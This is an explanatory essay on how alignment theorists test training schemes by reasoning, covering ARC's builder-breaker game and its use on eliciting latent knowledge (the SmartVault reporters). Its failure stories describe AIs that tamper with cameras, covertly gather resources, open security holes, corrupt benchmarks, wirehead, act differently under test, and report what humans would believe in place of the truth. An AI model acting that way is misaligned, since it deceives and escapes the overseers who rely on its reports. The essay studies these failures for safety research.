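# Builder-breaker reasoning, proof and written review as ways to catch mistakes in AI alignment theory

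## Why alignment theorists need ways to find mistakes without experiments

AI alignment is the field of research that aims to make artificial intelligence systems try to do what people want. Much of the work is experimental. Researchers train a model, test it, and change whatever went wrong. A smaller group, the theorists, designs ways to train AI systems much more capable than present ones. Nobody has such a system to test, so they look for mistakes in their designs by reasoning. In what theorists call the builder-breaker game, one person proposes a training scheme and another tries to describe a situation in which it fails. Some theorists try to prove mathematically that a scheme works, and others invite critics to attack it in writing. These are all theoretical checks, meaning tests of an idea that do not involve running an AI model.

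### Alignment, training and misalignment

Paul Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI and then moved to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the theory group that named the builder-breaker game. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he defined a system as aligned if it is trying to do what its users want and misaligned if it is trying to do something else, regardless of how competent it is.

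Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make a similar distinction between mistakes and misalignment in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. An AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance, has made a mistake. A system that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong, and whose answers survive human scrutiny, is misaligned. The difference matters for testing because ordinary safety engineering works well against mistakes, which involve no adversary, whereas a misaligned system may itself be the adversary. In *My research methodology*, Christiano uses the narrower term "egregiously misaligned" for the systems he most wants to rule out, which strategically deceive their developers and resist the developers' attempts to correct them.

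The worry is that developers could produce such a system unintentionally because of the way they make AI models. A modern model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Developers choose data and a way of scoring outputs rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line. A procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly makes small changes to the settings to improve the score. A training strategy specifies the examples, how outputs are scored, and who or what scores them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, people rate the model's outputs, and training moves the model towards outputs that people rate highly.

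A good training score does not show what a model has learned. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider how to train a model to report honestly what it knows, including things that humans cannot see. One obvious strategy is to train it only on questions whose answers humans can be sure of. Gradient descent might then find a model that reports what it knows, or one that reports what a human observer would believe. The two models give the same answers throughout training, so they earn the same score, and they differ only on questions that would fool a human.

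### What tests on present models leave open

The natural way to check an alignment strategy is to try it. In most technical fields, as the alignment researcher John Wentworth observes in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, people try a design, look at what goes wrong, and repeat. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to drop the idea.

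Alignment researchers have no safe way to test directly whether a powerful model will act against human interests once released, because releasing it to find out could be catastrophic. They instead rely on indirect evidence from honesty tests, staged attacks and trials on weaker models. Someone must then judge what this evidence implies about the powerful model after release, and Bowkis and colleagues consider human judgement on such questions systematically flawed.

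Some failures may not yet occur in any system available for testing. A strategy that relies on people catching a model's errors can work well while the model is weaker than the people who grade it, and stop working soon after it overtakes them. Christiano and colleagues fear that this could happen too quickly for anyone to devise a replacement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds the evidence so far insufficient to determine whether and how the capabilities and tendencies of today's systems would lead to a loss of human control.

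A failure can also be present but hidden. Wentworth compares RLHF to a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a management dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers are no better off. Human raters consistently overlook certain kinds of flaw, so training on their ratings favours outputs with those kinds of flaw.

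Capable models make this worse, because they can now often tell that they are being tested, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges. Some can change their behaviour in response, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, AAP's press notice on the safety report. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites an experiment in which models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks after extra training on texts that describe evaluation procedures. Some of the measured safety may therefore come from knowing what a test looks like.

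Alignment claims are also hard to establish by sampling because they concern what a system will not do, even under pressure, whereas mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores 99.9% on a benchmark, where the remaining 0.1% is the informative part. No finite set of observations can in general certify good behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs.

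Experiments are still very useful. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that worked on ten alignment failures that researchers can already measure, and found ways to reduce failures of this sort. The study did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and its measurements are still proxies for what a deployed model would do. Shah and colleagues base their case for experiments on an assumption they call continuity, that general capabilities will not jump far ahead of gradual increases in computing power and research effort. If that holds, developers can keep testing as models improve and discover a flawed assumption when it begins to matter. They accept that some theoretical approaches could give more robust guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time, since they find it plausible that powerful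 AI will arrive by 2030. It is reasonable to rely on continuity for failures that grow gradually and visibly. Continuity helps less with a failure that the model or the training process hides, because that failure may look like success at every step.

### Round time, misses and false alarms

A feedback loop is any procedure that lets researchers find out whether an idea is wrong while they can still change it. Experiments, objections and proofs can all serve this purpose. Comparing them requires knowing the round time, which is how long it takes to go from proposing an idea to getting a verdict, and the rates of two kinds of error. A miss is a real flaw that the check fails to find. A false alarm is an objection that leads researchers to reject a scheme over a flaw that is not real or would never occur.

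As an invented example, suppose a group has 100 candidate training strategies, 20 sound and 80 flawed. In 40 of the flawed ones the fault shows up in present models, and in the other 40 it would appear only in a much more capable system. Testing a strategy by experiment takes 50 days. Experiments catch 36 of the 40 visible faults and none of the others, and they wrongly reject 1 of the 20 sound strategies. A theorist looking for objections takes 2 days per strategy, misses 30% of the flawed strategies regardless of the kind of fault, and wrongly rejects 40% of the sound ones.

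| Check | Total time | Flawed strategies that pass | Sound strategies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment alone | 5,000 days | 44 | 19 |
| Objections alone | 200 days | 24 | 12 |
| Objections first, then experiment on the 36 survivors | 2,000 days | about 13 | about 11 |

The experiment misses more than half of the flawed strategies, and repeating it would not help much because it misses the 40 late faults every time. The theorist misses fewer flawed strategies and takes a twenty-fifth of the time, but rejects eight sound ones. If the two checks fail independently, using both gives a shortlist in which nearly half the strategies are sound. More flaws survive both checks if the theorist and the experimenters share a blind spot. According to Bowkis and colleagues, this kind of hidden dependence between pieces of evidence can make a safety assessment go badly wrong even when each piece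 is correct.

Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, gives an estimate of how long a round takes in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*. He says he commonly spends a day or two on one step, such as looking for a case that breaks an algorithm, and would start to worry after about three days without moving on to another. Christiano's explanation for this speed is that it is often easier to think of one story in which an algorithm fails than to work out how the algorithm behaves in practice.

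The false alarm rate is much harder to estimate. When ARC announced its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it could describe, for every training strategy it had thought of, a case in which the model would give clearly bad answers despite knowing better. It left open whether such cases would ever occur in practice. If they never do, a developer who discarded those strategies would have done so unnecessarily.

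The theoretical checks tend to produce different kinds of errors. In counterexample search, a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker looks for a scenario, consistent with what is known, in which the strategy gives a clearly bad result. This method is quick but prone to false alarms, because a conceivable scenario can be very unlikely.

In a proof, a theorist states assumptions about the model and its training and derives from them that the strategy has some desired property. A correct proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, but a real system may not meet them.

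In adversarial written review, critics look for faults in a written proposal and the proposer answers them in writing. How long this takes and which faults it misses depend on who is willing to read the proposal carefully.

### The dispute over whether theory gets real feedback

Not everyone accepts that reasoning of this kind corrects errors. *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) argues that any set of premises can lead in an enormous number of directions, that the premises are uncertain, and that any step may contain a mistake. Experiments correct mistaken reasoning, and without them later steps build on the mistakes. It says that fields lacking experimental evidence tend to split into schools, each with a charismatic founder and increasingly elaborate arguments against its rivals. One of its examples is chemistry before the seventeenth century. The essay tentatively suggests that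 the same happened in high-energy physics once new data became scarce, despite the intelligence of the physicists. It proposes deliberately provoking deception and similar failures in models too weak to do harm, and building theory from the results.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is sceptical of ARC's mathematical work because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, often through crude tricks. Neel Nanda, who studies the internals of neural networks at Google DeepMind, argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers fool themselves very easily without an objective task to test their ideas on. He recommends finding a proxy they can test today, even for goals that nobody can test yet.

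Christiano shares part of this worry. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued that an AI system's abilities might suddenly generalise far beyond its training, and that existing alignment methods would not keep up. Christiano replied that Soares was relying on intuition about where the hard part lay, and that this intuition had had little contact with reality or formal reasoning. He asked what computation the system would be running and why a given method would fail on it. He said that ARC's practice was to write down specific ways a system might think, such as long chains of deduction from valid premises, and to ask whether a proposed method would still work for each.

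The reply grants the sceptics that unaided intuition drifts, and holds that formal reasoning can correct it as well as experiment can. An example of Xu's makes the claim easier to judge. Two cameras watch a diamond. Camera x shows a diamond if the diamond is there (d) or if someone has hacked that camera, and camera y works the same way:

x = d OR h₁, y = d OR h₂

Now suppose the two hacks always happen together, so that a single h replaces h₁ and h₂. Both cameras then follow the formula d OR h, in which d and h are interchangeable. No method that uses only this formula can distinguish "the diamond is there" from "someone hacked the cameras", so the simplified model has left out something a solution would need. This argument does not show whether a real AI system resembles the simplified model. Xu thinks that theorists get poorer feedback than experimenters, but enough for steady progress.

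Another objection is that a researcher who counts only the difficulties that someone can spell out may miss those that nobody can spell out yet, and putting the problem into words may be the hardest part of alignment. Christiano replies that a difficulty need not be formal, as long as one can discuss examples of it and show how particular approaches fail on them. He also does not expect work on paper to be enough. In *My research methodology* he put the chance of finding a strategy that looks as if it works at 25 to 50%, and thought it about as likely as not that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter.

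Testing ideas against imagined cases is far older than AI. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates rejects the definition of justice as telling the truth and returning what one has borrowed. His counterexample is a friend who has gone mad and wants his weapons back. Computer scientists similarly judge an algorithm by its worst input, such as a network of two dense clusters with only two links between them. Christiano finds a closer parallel in early modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret and only gradually turned those stories into exact definitions. He concedes that a computer scientist can write out every link in a network, whereas nobody can fully specify a story about the world, so alignment theorists have less basis for judging which stories are plausible.

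## How the builder-breaker game is played

The game has two roles, but one person can play both. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says he alternates between thinking of an alignment algorithm and thinking of a story about how it fails. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) recommends the same alternation to develop a feel for the problem. ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge states the rules most fully. Christiano and colleagues wrote them for strategies that add a part called a reporter to an existing model and train the reporter to answer questions about what the model knows.

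### The five steps of a round

In an invented example, an AI model predicts what future inspection photographs of a bridge will show, and engineers want a reporter that tells them whether the steel has cracked. A round goes as follows.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. Here, the engineers train the reporter only on small, simple bridges, where the photographs let them be certain of the right answer.
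2. The breaker proposes a test case, meaning a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. Suppose the model has learned how cracks spread inside steel, while the engineers can judge only what shows on the surface.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that world. It would look up the model's own estimate of the cracks and put it into the engineers' words.
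4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. It would predict what an engineer would conclude from the photographs, which on small bridges earns the same score.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. The builder may ask for more detail and look for a contradiction, or argue that training would produce the honest reporter after all.

In step 5 the builder might ask how a model that works from photographs could have information about a crack inside the steel. The breaker could reply that the crack lets in water, which makes rust appear on the surface months later, so the model has to estimate the crack to predict the later photographs.

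To win, the breaker must argue that the model gives an unambiguously bad answer despite knowing better. ARC splits this into three claims. The first is that the model understands the question, for instance because it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. The second is that the answer is plainly wrong about something concrete. The third is that the model knows the answer is wrong, which is most likely when it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened. A model would meet all three conditions if it reported in January that a joint had no crack but predicted that the joint would rust in June. If the joint had only a hairline mark that engineers would argue about, the answer would not be plainly wrong. In ARC's own example, a thief who quickly swaps a diamond for a fake has clearly stolen it,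 but the case is much less clear if someone replaces its atoms one at a time over many years.

If the builder wins the argument, play goes back to step 2 and the breaker looks for a new test case. If the breaker wins, play goes back to step 1 and the builder needs a new strategy. In practice ARC often returns to step 3 first, so that the builder can improve the description of the honest reporter, perhaps by borrowing whatever made the bad reporter work. The strategy or the test case changes only when this exchange has settled.

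ARC hopes that the game will end either with a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which is then ready for testing in practice, or with a test case that defeats every strategy the players can think of and undermines the intuition that the problem ought to be solvable. Christiano counts the second result as a kind of victory. When he has many failure stories and no new ideas, he tries to merge the stories into one account of why alignment might be impossible, which could reveal what extra assumptions any working approach would need. A reader of his essay compared this with advice from Nancy Lynch, a theorist of distributed computing, on proving that a task is impossible. She and her colleagues would work on the proof until they got stuck, then look for an algorithm that performs the task, and keep alternating, because someone who works only on the proof may be trying to prove something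 false.

ARC was still searching for a solution in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC's current approach about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete.

Rohin Shah, the first author of the Google DeepMind paper on technical safety, noticed that the game has the same logical form as a family of techniques for checking and writing computer programs. The claim to establish is that there is a strategy s such that, for every plausible world w, s is safe in w. The procedure starts with any s and an empty list of worlds. It then repeats two searches:

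- Look for a world w in which s is unsafe. If there is none, s is the answer. Otherwise add w to the list.
- Look for a new s that is safe in every world on the list, and go back to the first search.

Each search is much easier than the original problem, because the builder only has to deal with a finite list of worlds. Software can sometimes complete the search for a bad world and establish that none exists, but a human breaker can only fail to find another one. Christiano accepts this limit and expects, at best, some convincing arguments and some years of unsuccessful attempts to tell a failure story. After that, he says, the task becomes explaining why no failure story can exist.

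### How much detail each side must give

A round usually starts with a loose idea that could lead to many different strategies, such as labelling only the data that people are confident about. The breaker first looks for a counterexample that defeats all of them. If that proves difficult, the builder fills in more details, which ARC describes as making the breaker's job easier. A loose idea contains little that anyone can contradict, and each added detail gives the breaker something specific to attack. If an algorithm became fully precise without anyone finding a failure story, Christiano would implement it. He regards writing the code as the last step in making it precise.

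The breaker has to describe only the details of a world that affect whether a training strategy works, which leaves out almost everything, including who is president. The breaker may also assume that the AI reasons by one simple procedure, as long as that is logically consistent and physically possible, even though a real network would be messier. The builder can object that the simplification leaves out something important, such as a feature of how people learn. The breaker then has to find a test case that includes it.

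ARC sets some counterexamples aside because it expects regularization, the standard techniques that discourage needlessly complicated models, to deal with them. For example, a reporter might answer every question correctly except in 2022, when it always answers "banana". Training data from other years would not reveal the problem.

Either side may be vague only when it could be more precise if asked. ARC compares this to a mathematician writing an informal proof that they expect they could formalise. If a vague counterexample turns out to have no precise version, the players have trusted their intuitions too far and should be more careful. But ARC also says that the players very rarely need full precision before they feel they know who will win. Since they seldom make their arguments fully precise, the rule depends on how well they judge what they could make precise.

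### What makes a failure story plausible

Shah asked Christiano how he knew when a failure story was strong enough to make him give up on an algorithm and look for another. Christiano replied that his bar is low, because he considers a story plausible until someone shows otherwise.

Shah thought that with so low a bar, the breaker could always win by telling the same story. Developers train a model to do some task but fail to consider some circumstance C. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they considered but fails in C, and then C happens. No training process covers every circumstance, so nobody can show that this story is implausible, and it would defeat every strategy. Shah could not see what would rule out this story but allow Christiano's.

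Christiano answered that a story has to explain how something bad happens. He starts with "Your algorithm failed and people died" and then fills in the gap, asking how the model is thinking and what about the rule of thumb and C leads to disaster. He usually begins by describing a model that behaves well in training and could kill people outside it. Then he tests the story by looking for a different model that training would favour more. If a new detail contradicts the others, he backtracks. He cannot specify a billion parameters one by one, so he presses for detail a limited number of times and then accepts the story as plausible enough.

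Shah did not think he and Christiano disagreed, but said he could not yet reproduce Christiano's judgement. Shah knows the field well and had the same worked examples, so two competent players may well judge the same story differently.

A failure story does not count if it requires the model to be too weak, since the worry is about very capable systems, or if it contradicts something people know about the world. When every algorithm looks doomed, Christiano may decide that alignment is possible only under some further assumption, state it openly, and discard the stories that violate it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain influence, people with aligned AI can do as well. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* recommends assuming the worst when success depends on a fact that nobody knows yet, such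 as how advanced systems will generalise from their training. When a reader asked exactly how strict the standard was, Christiano said he did not think he had to draw a firm line, provided that the most plausible remaining failure became less and less plausible over time.

### Three proposals and their failure stories

Christiano rejects a proposal if he can tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned system or is uncompetitive. An uncompetitive proposal costs so much more than an ordinary unaligned system that people would use the unaligned one instead. *My research methodology* applies this test to three proposals, the second and third of which were each partly a response to the failure of the one before.

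The first is human feedback. An AI sees the world through cameras and controls some machinery. Developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and another model learns to predict the ratings. The AI then searches for plans whose predicted videos would get high ratings.

In the failure story, the predictive model becomes more accurate about the world than the people who rate its videos. Under some plans, the AI gains influence in ways the model can predict but people can't see, and the AI could use that influence to tamper with the cameras. A faked scene can look better than anything that could really happen, so the search finds a plan to covertly gather resources and fake the scene. Christiano thinks something like this is pretty likely eventually, but far from certain, and might take a long time.

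He then adds detail to see whether the story still makes sense. The AI might change configuration files in a way that creates a security hole nobody understands and send an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. If its job were to design a computing cluster, it could corrupt the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance.

People cannot describe a plan that is beyond human understanding, so one reader retold the story with less intelligent characters. Some rather stupid goblins build an AI about as clever as an average human and reward it for assembling furniture. Goblins lose track of anything they cannot see for a few minutes. The AI learns to switch off the cameras, drag in finished furniture from the office next door, and collect the reward, and the goblins conclude that it can make furniture by magic.

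The second proposal, iterated amplification, gives the human raters AI assistants that can point out consequences they missed. To keep the assistants safe, developers train them only on tasks that can be split repeatedly into subtasks until a person can check the smallest ones directly. Several related proposals, including debate between AI systems, rely on the same principle, and Christiano looked for a story in which they would all fail.

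Suppose the AI learns about the world by using gradient descent to search for a good model of physics. The model it finds predicts what cameras will show and what happens off screen, such as which code is running on a distant computer. Those predictions are valuable and irreplaceable. But the search takes far more computation than the AI can do when it answers a question, and it produces too many intermediate results for the AI to memorise, so people cannot divide it into pieces for assistants to check. If people refuse to use a model they cannot check, their system is uncompetitive, but if they use it, the AI may again find a plan that hacks the cameras from off screen, and the assistants could not warn them.

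This failure story took years to change Christiano's view of amplification. Shah recalled that people objected early on that amplification would struggle to translate between two languages if each person involved knew only one of them. Christiano remembered discussing the example at a workshop in about 2016, when he thought the learning might take place inside the amplification process. Until mid-2017 he considered it plausible that amplification would work without many big changes, but by early 2018 he believed it needed fundamentally new ingredients. He had moved to more applied work in the meantime, and he said there were too many possibly broken parts to give each the attention it deserved. Mark Xu allows a day or two for finding a counterexample, but a proposer can take much longer to accept what it implies.

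The third proposal, imitative generalization, replaces the search over incomprehensible models with a search over models that people can understand. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* using photographs of dogs. In the labelled photographs every husky stands on snow. In the unlabelled ones some huskies stand on grass. An ordinary network could learn that white pixels in the lower half of the picture mean "husky", which fits the labelled photographs perfectly. Imitative generalization searches instead for written instructions z with the highest score, where xᵢ is a photograph and yᵢ its label:

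score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions, and the sum measures how well people predict the labels when they follow those instructions. A rule about white pixels and a rule about large, fluffy, wolf-like dogs predict the labelled photographs equally well. People find the rule about dogs far more plausible, so it scores higher, and they can use it to label the huskies on grass.

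For the camera problem, z would be a description of how the world works. Christiano hoped people could use it both to predict the next frame of video and to work out whether someone had hacked the camera.

### The physics story that turned out to be inconsistent

Against imitative generalization, Christiano told what he called an exotic story. The AI models the world purely in terms of atoms, and predicts everything else, including human behaviour, by simulating them. It can read its video data straight out of the simulated computer that stores the data. Call this description of the world L. To tell whether someone has hacked the camera, people would also need a second set of facts, H, about which atoms make up a camera or a person. But L already predicts the video without any help from H, so adding H changes only the plausibility term:

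score(L and H) = score(L) + log P(H | L)

Adding H always lowers the score, because the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative. If people gave H a one-in-eight chance of being right, adding it would lower the score by three bits, using base-2 logarithms, with no gain to offset the loss. The search therefore returns L alone. With L, people can predict the video perfectly but still cannot tell whether it shows what really happened.

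One reader objected that people would notice this and make the AI search again. But a second search using the same score would find the same description, and refusing to use it at all would make the strategy uncompetitive.

The story had a different problem. It depends on the AI reading its data off a simulated computer, so the simulation has to include the computer. But no computer can run a detailed physical simulation that includes itself. The story was therefore impossible, and imitative generalization had not yet been refuted.

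Christiano then repaired the story. The AI must treat some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but it could still use concepts that are lower-level than human ones or, more realistically, alien and simpler. If those concepts predict the video on their own, adding a translation into human concepts still makes the account less plausible and gains nothing, so the difficulty returns. He decided that this failure could probably happen and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalization.

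The episode is good evidence that the rules can catch the breaker's mistakes as well as the builder's. A specific claim about atoms turned out to be impossible, and Christiano withdrew it. But he was playing both roles, so finding the mistake depended on his willingness to look for it. The repaired story is also harder to attack, because "alien but simpler" commits the breaker to much less than "atoms" did. A builder who expects AI systems to think in roughly human concepts could not refute it by pointing out a contradiction. Christiano and colleagues consider that expectation plausible, but they think nobody knows enough to be confident of it.

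### Demski's cooperative reading

The alignment researcher Abram Demski argues in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that the game is better understood as cooperative. Both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe, and both are mapping out which proposals could work. The breaker is mainly responsible for preventing misses, and the builder for preventing false alarms.

In Demski's version, the builder constructs an argument for safety that states its assumptions, uses as few as possible, and ends in a meaningful guarantee. The breaker can show that an assumption is less plausible than it looks, or find a case that satisfies every assumption and still ends badly. A considerate breaker looks for the objection that rules out as many similar proposals as possible.

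He adds that people often mistake a breaker's objections for predictions. For example, a breaker may object that an AI system trained by reward might "wirehead", or seize control of its own reward signal. Reward signals cannot rule this out, because a system that cares about the signal itself earns the same rewards in training as one that cares about the task. Readers of the alignment literature could easily conclude that researchers are sure such systems will wirehead. But if someone proposed a plan that relied on wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if the system does not wirehead.

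Demski divides play into an early game, in which plans and objections are informal, and a late game, in which they are formal. In the early game, a good breaker tries to show that the whole approach is doomed. A fussy technical objection is therefore encouraging, because it suggests that the breaker finds the informal plan plausible and needs more detail to judge it. With some ideas, the players get stuck because nobody can define words such as "agent" or "optimization" well enough, and they learn which concepts need work.

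He also allows builders to argue for conclusions that are only probable. Suppose a plan depends on at least one of several fair coins landing heads, and the breaker objects that they might all land tails. With ten coins this happens about once in a thousand tries, which may be too often if failure would be catastrophic, but with a billion coins the builder can safely ignore the objection. ARC's version of the game, by contrast, accepts any counterexample, however improbable.

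Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that players who keep assuming the worst about each speculative danger end up exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". He gave the example of a model trained by reward to approach a diamond. The breaker would say that the model might come to care about the reward rather than the diamond, and the players would abandon simple reward training. Turner would rather ask which details of training decide what the model comes to care about, and run experiments to find out. Demski replied that the builder can answer the breaker that way, and that players should go back to abandoned branches when they get stuck elsewhere. Turner accepted this and said he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it. Demski still doubted that experiments on today's networks could settle such questions for much more capable ones.

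## The game in use on eliciting latent knowledge

ARC's attempt to solve ELK is the fullest record of the game in use. In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues presented it as a series of training strategies, each followed by the counterexample that defeated it. ARC then opened the game to the public and paid outsiders for strategies that forced the breaker to find a new counterexample.

### The SmartVault and its two reporters

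The game is set in the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot operate the building's many traps and sensors, so an AI system operates them. As in Christiano's human feedback proposal, a model called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system picks the sequence whose video people would rate highest.

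The danger is also the same. A plan too complicated for anyone to follow might replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. More cameras would make this harder to do, but the owner would then be adding sensors to keep up with their own security system, which Christiano and colleagues consider unnecessarily dangerous.

Researchers look for a solution in the predictor's internal calculations. To forecast what a hacked camera will show, the predictor must in some form represent the fact that someone hacked the camera. The reporter reads these calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest "no" would let the owner reject a plan without understanding the trick.

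In the test case, ARC's breaker supposes that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. One variable might stand for the voltage on a wire and another for whether the diamond is in the room. Given a video and a sequence of actions, the predictor calculates the probability of each value of the remaining variables. The people who write the training answers also reason with a Bayes net, but the variables in theirs are human concepts.

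In this world training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor has a separate variable for what lies at each point in space, the translator finds the point that holds the diamond and checks whether people would call that place "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and calculates what a person seeing them would conclude. If a thief hides the theft behind a convincing fake picture, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

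A small invented example shows why training may favour the simulator. Developers train the reporter on 1,000 questions that people have answered.

| Human answers | Translator matches | Simulator matches |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two errors | 998 | 1,000 |

If people answer everything correctly, the two reporters tie, and the scores don't lead training to favor either. If people make two mistakes, the simulator reproduces them and still matches every answer, while the translator gives the true answers and loses two points.

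Careful labelling helps only up to a point. If learning the translator takes 10,000 labelled examples, the rate of labelling errors has to be well below one in 10,000, and Christiano and colleagues consider the case where it takes a billion. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is sure that some alternative is better, training a critic to point out how a label might be mistaken, and rechecking the few examples that have an unusually large influence on what the reporter learns.

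They then set human error aside, because the translator would only tie even with perfect labels. If some other feature of training broke the tie in the translator's favour, it would also make up for a few errors. In the example, that advantage would have to outweigh two wrong answers.

### Four attempts at better training data

The builder first tries the strategy from the bridge example, training the reporter only on easy questions. Here a weak AI operates the vault, and its tampering with sensors is clumsy enough for anyone to notice. The strategy fails for the same reason as before, with the human simulator as the counterexample. The builder therefore needs correct labels for scenes that would fool a person watching.

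In the next strategy, a trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool colleagues, and then labels the footage. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the question wrong, while the translator agrees with the operator.

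The breaker answers with a reporter that reasons like a tireless observer. It checks all 100 weaknesses, finds number 9, and agrees with the operator too. It goes wrong only where the predictor failed to detect the trick, and the translator goes wrong there as well, so the scores tie again. The two reporters would still differ if the vault's AI used physics that no person knows, such as a property of transistors that corrupts a computer's memory under harmless-looking conditions. Someone who checked every human idea would still miss that, so the remaining obstacle is the limit of human understanding rather than what an observer happens to think of.

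The third strategy therefore uses AI assistants to improve human understanding. The assistants run experiments, test hypotheses and explain the results, and the operator uses this knowledge to plan tricks that an unassisted person could not invent or detect. ARC assumed, in the builder's favor, that methods such as iterated amplification would produce honest assistants that did science as well as they could.

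The counterexample concerns cost. Gradient descent built the predictor's knowledge by keeping whatever improved its predictions, whether or not anyone could understand it, whereas science adds ideas that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could well cost much more to train. If developers can spend only a little more than the predictor cost, the assistants may never learn everything the predictor knows, and a reporter that imitates the best-informed person the developers can afford will match every label.

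This counterexample is weaker than the others because it rests on a claim about relative efficiency that nobody has established. Christiano and colleagues accepted that a builder could win the round by showing that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can learn, but they did not see how a builder would show it. Under the rules, that was enough for the breaker to win.

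The fourth strategy is imitative generalization, which Barnes illustrated with huskies. A search makes the discoveries instead of people. It looks for the changes to the human Bayes net that let people predict best, and it may use as much computing power as training the predictor would. People then adopt the changed net, use it to operate the vault, and label the videos. If the search works as intended, it removes the gap between what science and gradient descent can discover.

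The breaker responds with ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of concepts that a person or model uses to describe the world. The builder hoped that the search would add facts about transistors and leave the concepts "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the description that predicts best may drop those concepts, or keep the words and change what they refer to, which is worse if nobody notices. People could then predict every frame of video and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was there.

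Christiano's story about an AI that thinks only in atoms is an extreme case of ontology mismatch, and he and his colleagues do not expect to see one like it in practice. Another example would be an AI that forecasts society from principles that never mention what any individual wants or believes. Christiano and his colleagues worry most about messier mismatches that fit neither description. They point to large language models, in which researchers recognise some of the internal calculations but do not recognise many others.

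The builder can still reply that understanding a description may be much easier than discovering it. Suppose aliens were simulating our universe and gave us the code, with enough computing power to run it and watch ourselves on video. Finding the code unaided might have taken tens of thousands of years, but working out which parts of it correspond to people and tables might take only a few years, and the right match might be obvious once someone found it.

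Christiano and colleagues did not think this was enough. They wanted a procedure for recognising the right match in any Bayes net the breaker might supply, and they had none. They still faced the original problem, in which a model predicts extremely well, its variables mean nothing to people, and training on labelled answers might produce either reporter. They called the problem of finding the match "ontology identification" and could not say whether it made up 50% or 5% of ELK's remaining difficulty.

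### Penalties on the reporter's calculations

Since better labels had not distinguished the reporters, the builder turned to how each one calculates its answers. Developers can add a penalty to the training score based on some feature of a model, such as its size. If two reporters give equally good answers, training should then favour the one with the lower penalty.

A penalty on complexity looks promising because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only something like a dictionary. The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger, which makes the translator bigger but not the simulator, because the human model stays the same size. As an invented example, suppose the simulator always needs 10 million settings and the translator needs one for every 1,000 variables in the predictor. With a billion variables, the translator needs 1 million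 settings, so the penalty favors it. With 100 billion variables, the translator needs 100 million settings, so the penalty favors the simulator.

A penalty on computing time has a similar problem, but Christiano and colleagues found one difference encouraging. To imitate a person's conclusions, the simulator may have to solve hard reasoning problems that the predictor has already solved, whereas the translator could reuse the predictor's work. The breaker has to assume that the questions people ask never require reasoning that hard. ARC could not rule out that some clever set of questions would make honesty the faster policy, and left the idea open.

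A subtler penalty relies on the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out what the camera will show, so an honest reporter can stop reading early, while a simulator has to wait for the video. The breaker imagines a robber who first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and who will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera is rigged, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may still take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict the owner's belief therefore finishes before the honest one, and it answers that the diamond is safe.

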